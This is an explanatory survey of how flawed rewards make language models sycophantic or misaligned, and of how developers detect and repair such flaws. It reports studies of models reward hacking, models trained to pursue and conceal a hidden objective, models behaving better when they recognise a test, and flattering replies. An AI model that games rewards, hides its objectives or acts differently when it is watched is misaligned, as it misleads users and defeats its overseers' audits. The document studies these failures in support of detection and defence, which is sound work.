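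Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could inoculate a model in advance against the wider misconduct that can follow from learning to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But when it then learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ran from 0.37 to 0.55, against 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. A model's stated view of reward hacking is thus a poor guide to how learning to cheat will affect it. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and misconduct. The documents alone also raised misconduct on one test, though leaving that test out did not change the ranking.

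### Character traits as directions

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, its *activations*. *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats a character trait as a direction in the space of these numbers. To find the direction for sycophancy, researchers collect replies under prompts that encourage sycophancy and under prompts that discourage it, then subtract one average from the other:

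v = mean(h | sycophantic replies) − mean(h | other replies),

where h stands for the activations. As Lambert explains, a short description of the trait is enough to start the process. Researchers can use v as a steering vector, as Kirk and colleagues did to make their chatbot more or less personal. The position of h along v also gives a way to monitor the trait while the model is in use.

The direction can also help screen training data. A developer runs both the proposed replies and the replies the model would have given through the model, then compares their average positions along v. If the proposed replies lie further towards sycophancy, training the model to imitate them will probably make it more sycophantic. This comparison could flag a dataset even if no single reply looks objectionable.

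*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified internal features that resembled a misaligned character and predicted broad misconduct. Other researchers reported that training models on different kinds of bad advice changed them along nearly the same internal direction. If that held generally, developers could detect every kind of misconduct by monitoring that one direction.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that different training datasets do not always produce the same direction. The directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made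 its misconduct worse. A monitor built from one dataset may therefore miss the effects of another.

Their own predictor uses the model's activations before training. For each of 822 test prompts, they calculated how far these activations lay from the average for the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts farther from that average tended to get less harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The same distances hardly correlated with harm before training (−0.07). They reported results for the layer that predicted best, which makes the correlation after training look somewhat stronger, but the pattern held across many layers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations before training could predict a model's alignment scores afterwards.

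Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that a model switches to an evil character, because when they prompted a model to be evil, distance from the training data made no difference. This evidence rules out a complete switch, but the model could still adopt a character that appears more strongly in messages resembling the training data, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results.

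### Artificial data, leading questions and small effects

*Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that earlier demonstrations of reward hacking typically rely on artificial interventions, such as telling the model to cheat or training it mostly on selected examples of cheating. Anthropic used coding tasks from real training, but had also given the model documents about cheating. Jose and Stastny put hints in the prompt. The insecure-code experiments are artificial too, because no real chatbot is trained mainly on insecure code.

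Diluting the training data can greatly reduce the misalignment that standard tests detect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But after training on a mixture with only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a prompt told it to format them as Python code. In terms of the simplified model, the ordinary conversations lowered g but not c. The objection is therefore strong against claims of universal misconduct, but much weaker against the claim that a habit survives in settings like the one where it was learned.

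Test questions might also invite bad answers. Li and colleagues, for instance, kept only prompts that a model told to be evil could answer harmfully. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) checked for this effect in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* by asking the same questions of control models, which had learned good answers to the same training prompts. The controls hardly changed, so the questions alone did not produce the misconduct. The wording of the training data still matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice datasets as code, or code datasets as advice, without changing the content, misconduct fell by 52.5% on average.

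Superficial features can also distort claims about recovery. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced broad misconduct in Qwen2.5-14B by training it on risky financial advice. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to undo the misconduct and protect the model against a second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the protection disappeared once the researchers matched their lengths.

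The size of the effect varies widely between models. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct outside the subject of the training data. Their score is the rise in misconduct divided by the largest possible rise, so an increase from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The table gives averages over the datasets for six of the models.

| Model | All eight kinds | Sycophancy | Deception |
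|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.438 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.127 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.223 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.005 | 0.583 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.011 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

Size does not explain the differences. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since it did almost seven percentage points worse on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Qwen3.8's near-zero score may reflect its unusual design, because the training method left part of the network untouched. The deception scores look large partly because the models already deceived in 46–70% of these tests, which left little room for a rise. For Gemma-4-31B, a score of 0.425 means a rise of 13 to 23 percentage points. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so another run might give different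 scores.

The eight questions from the original study can miss much of this. After training on insecure code, the eight models gave no misaligned answers to those questions on average, compared with about 20% for GPT-4o. Yet their discriminatory answers rose by an average of 0.18 on Domingues and colleagues' scale. Training on one set of sycophantic replies raised the other kinds of misconduct by 0.33 on average. Learning to flatter therefore led to wider misconduct in these models, although the replies were sycophantic by design and made up the whole dataset. Nobody has yet shown the same for the slight excess of agreement that ordinary preference training produces.

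## How reward flaws are found before release

GPT-4o's flattery and ChatGPT's goblins reached users before OpenAI knew what had caused them. Developers can look for such faults earlier by examining the reward before training with it, testing the finished model, or running old conversations through the new model and counting what goes wrong. Most of these methods find only faults that somebody thought to look for, and some become unreliable when the model recognises a test.

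### Pairs of replies that differ in one feature

The most direct check is to give the reward model two replies that differ in only one feature and compare the scores. If adding praise to the café reply raises its score while the advice stays the same, the model is wrongly rewarding praise.

Pairs of replies that differ in only one way are hard to make. Developers usually ask a language model to rewrite a reply with more of the feature, but rewriting tends to change other things, such as the smoothness of the prose. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting twice and comparing the two rewrites. Suppose a frank reply about the café scores 1.0. A language model adds praise, and the new version scores 1.6. The language model then removes the praise, and this third version scores 1.3 because it is still smoother than the original. The first two versions differ by 0.6, but the two rewrites, which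 are equally smooth, differ by only 0.3. At β = 0.1, an uplift of 0.3 multiplies the odds of praise by about 20, while 0.6 would multiply them by about 400. On several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length and complexity than the double rewrite did, and smaller ones for sentiment.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to audit four open reward models and three LLM judges for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The *skew* is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and the *miscalibration rate* is the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's. Both are needed because comparing a model's skew with people's doesn't show exactly how often they disagree.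 If a model prefers the flattering version in 80 of 100 pairs and people prefer it in 50, they disagree on at least 30 pairs and possibly as many as 70.

On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with it more than half the time. Both the reward models and people strongly preferred lists, so they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. The reward models and people each chose the flattering version in about half of the sycophancy pairs, whereas the LLM judges chose it in roughly 75–85%. A developer who replaces human raters with an LLM judge may therefore be adding a bias towards flattery. People are an imperfect standard too, since they chose the flattering version about half the time although it was meant to add only flattery.

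A small audit can miss a small uplift. Suppose goblins add 0.1 to the average score, as in the earlier estimate for ChatGPT, and other accidental differences between the paired replies have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.05 and the uplift is only two standard errors from zero, but with 1,000 pairs it is more than six standard errors from zero.

Testing directly for a bias, such as a preference for replies that mention goblins, requires someone to think of it first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find biases without naming them in advance. It generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of replies, then keeps those that still hold when the replies are altered. This produced six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language. So small a sample would almost certainly miss a word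 that appears only a few times in 100,000 replies.

### Benchmarks for reward models

A benchmark tests a reward model on replies whose quality is already known. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished messages from real users. For nearly all of them, the reward model scores one good reply and three bad ones, and passes if it scores the good one highest. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and *ties*, where several answers are equally correct. The best reward model listed scored 84.1 out of 100 overall, but only 66.3 on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

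The ties questions, which each have several correct answers, are the closest thing in the benchmark to a test for verbal tics. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a reward model loses points if its scores for them differ by more than the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers. A reward for mentioning goblins is an arbitrary preference of the same kind, but the benchmark would reveal it only if some of the correct answers mentioned goblins.

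A reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it will pick the best of several replies, but it predicts the results of reinforcement learning less reliably. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 replies on tests that included mathematics, coding and factual questions, and benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results. They then used 17 reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. Decent reward models all led to similar results, whether they had scored 49.8 or 68.5 on the benchmark. Some of the highest scorers barely improved the policy, apparently because they had been built from a different language model than the one being trained.

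Other comparisons are no more encouraging. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' tastes, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning. Judging by their exact values, these correlations appear to be based on only six reward models, so chance could easily have produced them.

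Malik and colleagues' later results also mostly measure ability rather than conduct. A reward model could improve a policy's mathematics while teaching it to flatter, and none of the six parts of RewardBench 2 tests for flattery.

### Tests for flattery and false claims

Developers can instead test the trained model's behaviour. Cheng and colleagues did this with a benchmark called *ELEPHANT* (2025), which produced the measurements of emotional validation described at the start. They also applied its criteria to datasets of human preferences and found that these datasets reward socially sycophantic replies too.

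Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four recent chatbots on part of this benchmark. They submitted 1,000 forum posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. GPT-4o then marked whether each reply validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's framing. Another test, which doesn't require a judge, gives the chatbot two versions of the same quarrel, one from each side, and has it say only whether the narrator is at fault. If the chatbot clears both narrators, it has contradicted itself.

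Klem and Peters sent the same prompts to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through their ordinary apps and through the programming interfaces (APIs) that researchers normally use. The apps were generally more sycophantic, with an odds ratio of up to 7.56. At that ratio, a chatbot that validated 40% of authors through the API would validate about 83% in the app. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was an exception, clearing both narrators in 82.3% of quarrels through the API but only 43% in the app. Apps add their own system prompts and may add memory, so a developer needs to test the product people will use. A review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies had relied mainly on APIs.

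The scores also depend on what counts as sycophancy. Klem and Peters report that, among the same group of models, Gemini ranked as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic on a test of agreement with factual claims. A chatbot that clears both narrators may sometimes be showing general leniency rather than sycophancy, because it can't answer that both people have a point.

A developer can find out when a fault appeared by repeating a test after each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) did this with the sycophancy test ELEPHANT for every released checkpoint of three training pipelines. Many replies from the base models were degenerate, so the paper also reports rates for coherent, relevant replies alone. Otherwise, sycophancy might appear to rise only because the model had learned to answer.

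A single reply can't show whether an agent gives in when the user insists. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models with a simulated user that sends five messages and adapts to the replies. In the running example, a team lead insists without evidence that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and wants the model to draft a complaint. The model can fail by agreeing that the delay was deliberate or by ignoring the team lead's frustration, and a judge scores these failures separately. Under pressure, the eight models tested either gave in or, when instructed to put accuracy first, became cold and paternalistic. Pulipaka and colleagues also object that the ELEPHANT benchmark counts warranted sympathy as sycophancy, which could push developers towards cold agents.

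Their failure rates do not describe everyday use, because they built each of the 500 scenarios twice and, where possible, kept a version on which one DeepSeek model had failed. This makes the test harder, perhaps especially for similar models.

Testers also need long conversations to find false claims of human experience. In the test by Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, which also used simulated users, most of the 14 human-like behaviours first appeared after several turns. Asking questions that invite such claims also helps testers find them. In ordinary use, GPT-5.4 makes such a claim in about one of every 2,900 replies, so a sample of 500 ordinary replies would have an 84% chance of containing none.

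### Auditing by another model

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free tool that automates much of this work. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to explore, such as a user who claims expertise and proposes a bad idea. An auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model extracts quotations from the transcript and then scores it on 36 scales, so researchers can read the most worrying transcripts first.

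In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 encouraged users' delusions, an extreme form of sycophancy, far less than earlier Claude models had. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a later comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the strongest overall results. Anthropic was testing its own models alongside its competitors', and found slight evidence that some judge models favour their own family. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on which seeds the researcher chose.

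*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such audits work on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. An investigator model had ten guesses at the behaviour. Flattery was easy to find by chatting because it showed in ordinary replies. Deference to users was harder to find. The investigator identified it in 17 of 64 runs by chatting and in 41 of 64 with summaries of Petri's conversations. Across all 14 behaviours, however, those summaries lowered the success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so a developer worried about a companion app would need to write others.

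Models can often recognise these staged conversations as tests, and may behave better in them than in real use. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote seeds and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. Together, the two changes cut the rate at which Claude models voiced awareness of the test by a median of 47.3%, though models might have suspicions they do not voice. The added realism also made some opportunities for misconduct so subtle that models missed them. According to Anthropic, an add-on for the third version runs the test with a product's real system prompt and surrounding software.

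### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked four teams to work out what a model had been trained to hide. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain how to build such a model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Researchers first train it on invented documents that describe 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate even where chocolate makes no sense. They then reward it for exploiting most of these biases, and finally train it to hide that it does so. In the replication, the model also exploited biases it had not been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

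*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several of the original teams found the objective and some of the specific biases. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. Outside auditors of a commercial chatbot usually lack that access too.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that attempted the same puzzle. A single agent solved it 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Searching the training data and inspecting the model's internal features helped most. The researchers had used the puzzle while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on a new one.

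Talking to the model was less productive. In the original game, asking it to write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a third-person description of the assistant revealed something in 11.4%. Neither method worked in the replication. However, Sheshadri and colleagues found one internal feature that became active wherever the model applied a bias, whether it was adding needless decimals, recommending films or urging the user to vote.

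*Diff Mining* (2026) exposed the planted biases by comparing the probabilities of tokens before and after training. The tokens that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the biases. The method looks well suited to finding verbal tics, because a developer could notice that "goblin" had become more likely even if it never appeared in the sampled replies. It requires access to both versions of the model, and nobody has shown that it would detect a change as slight as the one behind ChatGPT's goblins.

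### Replaying old conversations

In OpenAI's replay method, which the company calls deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent conversations, delete everything after each one, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misconduct, and graders count the known kinds to forecast how often they will occur after release. The same graders later count them in live use to check the forecast.

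Across several GPT-5 releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7. The method was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was more accurate in 9 of the 20 categories of misconduct, and on average the method's forecasts were no better than that assumption. Large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model, and for those the method beat the assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

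When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with 99–100% of those from conventional evaluations. The conventional set consisted of tasks such as coding, exam questions and scheming scenarios, so the figures do not measure how often a model would recognise a request for personal advice as a test.

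Each replay covers only one new reply, after a history that the older model helped write. It could miss flattery that builds up as the new model responds to its own earlier praise. However, Williams and colleagues saw no clear improvement when they simulated several turns.

Detecting a change in how often a model uses a rare word requires a large sample. Suppose "goblin" appears in 2 replies per 100,000 from the old model and 5.5 from the new one. In 100,000 replayed replies, the developer would expect five or six that contain the word. But if 10,000 other words were equally rare and had not changed, about 170 of them would appear six times or more by chance. In a million replies, the developer would expect 55 such replies instead of 20, an increase that chance would almost never produce even among 10,000 words. Counting words takes little compute and can reveal changes that nobody suspected.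 An audit that looks only for misconduct would probably miss this change, because mentioning a goblin in a metaphor breaks no rule.

OpenAI also searches past conversations for points where the user's mood worsens, then uses AI judges to assess whether ChatGPT was responsible. This can uncover faults that nobody had listed, but it is bad at detecting flattery, which usually improves the user's mood.

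### Expert testers and A/B tests

Expert testers talk to a new model for hours and report anything odd. They can notice faults that nobody told them to look for. Some of OpenAI's testers, for example, sensed that something was off before the release of the update that made GPT-4o flattering. Testers' reports are hard to weigh, though, because a tester can't easily say how much a model has changed. Testers are also unlikely to see a rare verbal tic. If a word appears in 5.5 replies per 100,000, a tester who reads 300 replies has less than a 2% chance of seeing it.

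A/B tests involve many people in real use, so the model has few signs that it is being tested, but they detect a fault only if it affects what the developer measures. OpenAI's users liked the flattering update, and Meta's model for predicting heart reactions, which the team used to compare releases, would probably have scored it highly too. Adding more users would only have measured their approval more precisely. Developers could make an A/B test more useful by having reviewers grade a sample of replies from each version for flattery, or by asking users weeks later how the advice turned out.

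### Which method suits which fault

The table compares how well the methods would detect GPT-4o's flattery and a tic that appears only a few times per 100,000 replies. The last two columns are judgements based on the evidence above, because nobody has tried all seven methods on the same fault.

| Method | Must someone suspect the fault? | Main cost | Effect of recognising a test | Flattery | Rare tic |
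|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Usually | Rewrites and human judgements | None, as no chatbot takes part | Likely to catch | Only if someone names the word |
| Reward-model benchmark | Yes, when writing the questions | Low once it exists | None | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Sycophancy test | Yes | Thousands of graded replies | Could hide the fault | Likely | No |
| Automated audit | Partly, through the seeds | Many long conversations between models | Could hide the fault | Likely with suitable seeds | Unlikely |
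| Replay | No for word counts, partly for conduct | Access to users' conversations | Small | Likely if graders look for it | Likely with a million replies |
| Expert testers | No | Skilled people's time | Unclear | Possible, but hard to prove | Unlikely |
| A/B test | Yes, when choosing the measure | Exposing users to the fault | Small | May reward it | Only if it counts words |

A standard sycophancy test would plausibly have caught the flaw in GPT-4o, since users noticed the change within days and suitable test questions already existed. Matched pairs might have shown even earlier that the thumbs signal favoured flattery, but the developer would have had to score them with all the reward signals combined, because the fault may not have appeared in any one signal alone.

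To catch a gradual increase in flattery, the developer needs to compare each release with a fixed older model as well as its predecessor, using the same conversations. For a verbal tic, word counts in replayed conversations can show which word has become common. Comparing the reward scores of matched responses with and without that word can then help identify the reward signal responsible, before the habit gets into the next model's training data.

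## Which remedies have been tested, and how well they work

A developer who finds a flaw in a reward has to fix it without creating another. Inoculation prompting, described earlier, limits how far a rewarded habit spreads but does not change the reward. The remedies below change the reward or how strongly training optimizes for it. Most published tests used small models, often with another language model as the judge, and companies have disclosed little about the remedies they use.

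### Teaching a reward model what to ignore

Reward models often favour a feature such as jargon because of the comparisons they were trained on. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of the reward models they had audited. When only one answer in a pair used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models exaggerated such patterns. In test pairs that differed mainly in one feature, people were slightly less likely to choose the answer with more of it (an average correlation of −0.12), but a strong reward model was more likely to (+0.36).

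To correct this, they added training comparisons that contradict the pattern. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the answer that raters had rejected, and recorded the originally preferred answer as better than this rewrite. A reward model that scores jargon too highly ranks such a pair wrongly, and training corrects it. Afterwards, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%, and their scores on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed.

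The effect varied by feature. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain that the reward models chose the flattering answer less often than people did even before the repair, so the extra training overcorrected them. Their training data makes this likely, because the added feature always appears in the worse answer. The reward model learns that the feature is bad, when for lists it should learn that the feature is irrelevant. For sycophancy, the increase may not be a failure. People chose the flattering version about half the time, so a reward model that rejects flattery more firmly than they do will disagree with them more often.

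*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a way to train a reward model to ignore features that shouldn't affect its scores. The method takes two answers to the same question, attaches both to an unrelated question, and labels the pair a tie. Neither answer addresses the new question, so training on the tie discourages the model from preferring one just because it has bullet points. The method also adds pairs that differ in a quality that should matter, made by improving a rejected answer or degrading a good one.

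Other researchers have deliberately added a bias to training data, so they know exactly what a remedy should remove. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trained a Llama 3 model partly on 1,727 examples that linked good replies with the words "Yes, you are right." A reward model designed to separate quality from such accidental features made the phrase less common in the trained model's replies. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added flattering phrases to part of a preference dataset and found that an ordinary reward model was generally the least accurate of those compared, particularly when much of the data was contaminated. These tests are easier than the real problem because flattery seldom comes in one fixed phrase, and a model that stops writing "Yes, you are right" can still agree in other words.

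All of these methods require somebody to name the unwanted feature first, so they would help against goblins only after a developer had noticed them.

### Penalising internal signs of sycophancy

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, looked for flattery in the reward model's activations instead of in the wording of replies. They trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to tell from these activations whether the reward model was reading a sycophantic reply. The probe gives each reply a score S, which is positive for sycophancy, and the new reward is

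R − λS,

where R is the original reward. They chose λ so that an increase of one standard deviation in the sycophancy score costs three-quarters as much as an increase of one standard deviation in the original reward earns. A reply that is one standard deviation better by the original reward but two standard deviations more sycophantic therefore ends up 0.5 behind.

In a test of the penalty, a chat model gave feedback on 300 poems. The user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion, and GPT-4 judged which feedback was most positive. When the reply with the highest original reward was chosen from up to 32 candidates, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion as the number of candidates grew. With the penalty, it depended less on the user's opinion.

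However, a model that lavishly praised every poem would also pass this test, since its feedback would not depend on what the user thought. Papadatos and Freedman only selected among replies and did not train a policy. The probe's score is another proxy, and reinforcement learning might find kinds of flattery that the probe misses. The researchers acknowledge that probes can be brittle. The method also needs access to the reward model's internal activity, which outsiders seldom have.

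*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports problems with earlier fixes for sycophancy. One team trained four models on synthetic examples in which the right answer did not depend on the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by 20% on average on the kind of survey question used in training, but not on questions about politics or philosophy. Another team used a steering vector for sycophancy. Subtracting the vector reduced sycophancy, as intended, but so did adding it, so the vector cannot have captured sycophancy alone. The paper proposes a narrower intervention that finds the internal features linked to sycophancy and fine-tunes only those. This avoids both the reward model and the large dataset that other remedies need.

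### Repairing a hand-written reward

People write some rewards as formulas or checklists, which may be right about most things but badly wrong about a few. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep such a reward and learn a correction to it from comparisons. In one of their test tasks, an agent in a small grid should water tomatoes. The reward counts tomatoes that look watered, and standing on the sprinkler square makes them all look watered, so an agent trained on this reward never waters all the tomatoes.

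Each round of the repair works as follows:

- An algorithm trains an agent on the current reward.
- Raters compare the agent's runs with those of an older reference policy, which need not be very good.
- The correction changes as little as possible where the hand-written reward already ranks a pair correctly.
- Where the reward ranks a pair wrongly, the correction prefers to lower the score of the worse run instead of raising the score of the better one.

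In the tomato task, this removes the reward for the sprinkler square and leaves the rest unchanged. The other tasks were setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling self-driving cars as they join a motorway. All four tasks were simulations. After two rounds, the repaired reward outperformed every alternative in three of the tasks and matched the best of them in the traffic task. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

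None of the tasks involved conversation. A formula took the place of human raters, comparing runs by the true reward with some random noise, and each round used between 361 and 6,241 comparisons. Real raters may share the flaw that the correction is meant to fix. If they like flattery, the correction will reward it. Still, the idea suits a chatbot with a faulty rubric, because raters would compare each newly trained agent with an older one and so focus on whatever the reward had just taught it, such as suddenly saying goodbye more often.

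### Pushing less hard on the reward

A developer who cannot find the flaw in a reward can limit how far training follows it. The KL penalty and early stopping both do this, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, neither gave better replies than the other at the same distance from the starting model. The difficulty is knowing when to stop. Their formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b log d), shows what bad timing costs. If the true score peaks at a distance d*, then at k times that distance the policy keeps a fraction

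k(1 − log k)

of the largest possible gain, whatever the values of a and b. At half the best distance it keeps 85% of the gain, at twice the distance 61%, and at about 2.7 times the distance nothing. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early. Outside such experiments there is no gold model to reveal the peak, so developers use warning signs, like Nie and colleagues' rule of keeping a new version's win rate under the reward model below 65%.

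Both remedies also need a good reference model. If an assistant already flatters people after imitation training, a KL penalty tends to preserve the flattery. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that weakening the penalty to escape a poor reference lets the policy exploit the reward.

*Ensembles* use several reward models, usually trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Suppose three of them score an oddly formatted reply at 3.0, 0.4 and 0.5, and a plain good reply at 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. The odd reply has the higher average, 1.3 against 1.0, but the plain reply wins if the developer uses each reply's lowest score. Ensembles protect against mistakes that only some models make. They do nothing about flattery if every model learned to reward it from the same raters. Training and running several reward models also takes several times as much computation.

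Miao and colleagues penalise a change inside the policy instead. At the network's final layer, they add up the absolute sizes of the activations going in and subtract the same sum for those coming out. They call the difference *energy loss*. It grew during reinforcement learning with all the models they tested, and it was especially large in replies that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking. Their training reward is

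r − η |ΔE_start − ΔE_now|,

where ΔE_start is the energy loss of the imitation model on the same message, ΔE_now is that of the current policy, and η sets the size of the penalty.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred replies from a Llama 3 model trained this way and how often it preferred the alternative. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Alternative | Helpfulness messages: won / lost | Harmlessness messages: won / lost |
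|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 76% / 7% | 78% / 10% |
| KL penalty | 59% / 11% | 46% / 21% |
| Length penalty | 69% / 9% | 52% / 18% |
| Ensemble, average score | 64% / 9% | 66% / 11% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 48% / 15% | 63% / 13% |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 59% / 10% | 64% / 12% |

The new penalty won every comparison, but it beat all the older remedies by less than it beat unprotected training, which suggests that they help too. On harmlessness messages, the plain KL penalty came closest. Miao and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves, and a team usually tunes its own method with the most care. Their theory links high energy loss to replies that are less relevant to the user's message. Flattery about a cold-soup café is relevant to a message about the café, so it is not obvious why this penalty would catch it.

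### Weights and minimum standards

In a weighted sum of rewards, a high score on one reward can make up for a low score on another, and the weights determine how high it must be. Suppose an LLM judge scores accuracy from 0 to 1, a reward model scores charm with no upper limit, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The frank reply about the café gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for charm, for a total of 0.78. A flattering reply with 0.3 for accuracy and 1.0 for charm totals only 0.51. But training keeps pushing the total up, and once it produces an equally inaccurate reply with a charm score of 2.0, that reply beats the frank one by 0.81 to 0.78.

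Raising the weight on accuracy to 0.9 only delays this. The frank reply then scores 0.86, and the inaccurate one scores higher once its charm passes 5.9. If the developer instead requires accuracy of at least 0.8 and rewards charm only among replies that meet it, the inaccurate reply is excluded however charming it becomes.

A minimum standard of 0.8 does not reward accuracy above 0.8, so a reply with an accuracy of 0.8 and slightly more charm now beats the frank reply with 0.9. If the standard applies only to the average, an agent can meet it by scoring 0.9 on nine replies in ten and 0 on the tenth, because its average is 0.81. An absolute rule can also be wrong, like AnthroDial's zero score for any conversation in which the agent mentioned being an AI.

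Han and colleagues' experiment with heart reactions shows how such a standard might work. A minimum helpfulness score of 1.45 would have ruled out the higher weight on hearts, which scored 1.28, but not the lower weight, which scored 1.46. A limit of 12% on safety violations would have ruled out both.

Shapira and colleagues derive a remedy for sycophancy from the constraint that reward training must not make the policy agree with false beliefs more often than the reference model did. Of the policies that meet this constraint, they find the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. Developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the reward for every agreeing reply.

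If the requirement applies to each message separately, the size of the penalty follows from the formula for the best policy. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among the agreeing replies and m₀ the average among the correcting ones. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, and a penalty c divides them by exp(c/β). The two effects cancel when

c = β log(m₁ / m₀),

and no penalty is necessary if m₁ is the smaller number. In the earlier example about muscle turning into fat, agreeing replies each scored 0.2 more than corrections, and training at β = 0.1 raised agreement from 20% to 65%. A penalty of 0.2 would keep it at 20%. A fixed penalty of 0.1 would let it rise to 40%.

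The penalty doesn't make the agent more honest than it was before reward training, since 20% of replies still endorse the mistake. It also requires the developer to know which replies agree and which users are mistaken. If the system mistakes a user's true belief for a false one, it will penalise the agent for confirming it. Shapira and colleagues describe their experiments as tests of when rewards favour agreement and whether this predicts a model's later behaviour, so their evidence about the cause of the problem is stronger than their evidence for the remedy.

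### Feedback after the consequences

The café's owner rates advice months before the first winter. In *hindsight simulation*, a language model predicts what the user would probably do after reading a reply and what would happen next, and the rater sees this prediction before judging the reply. A rater who has read about an empty café in January is less likely to reward the reply that offered to draft the menu.

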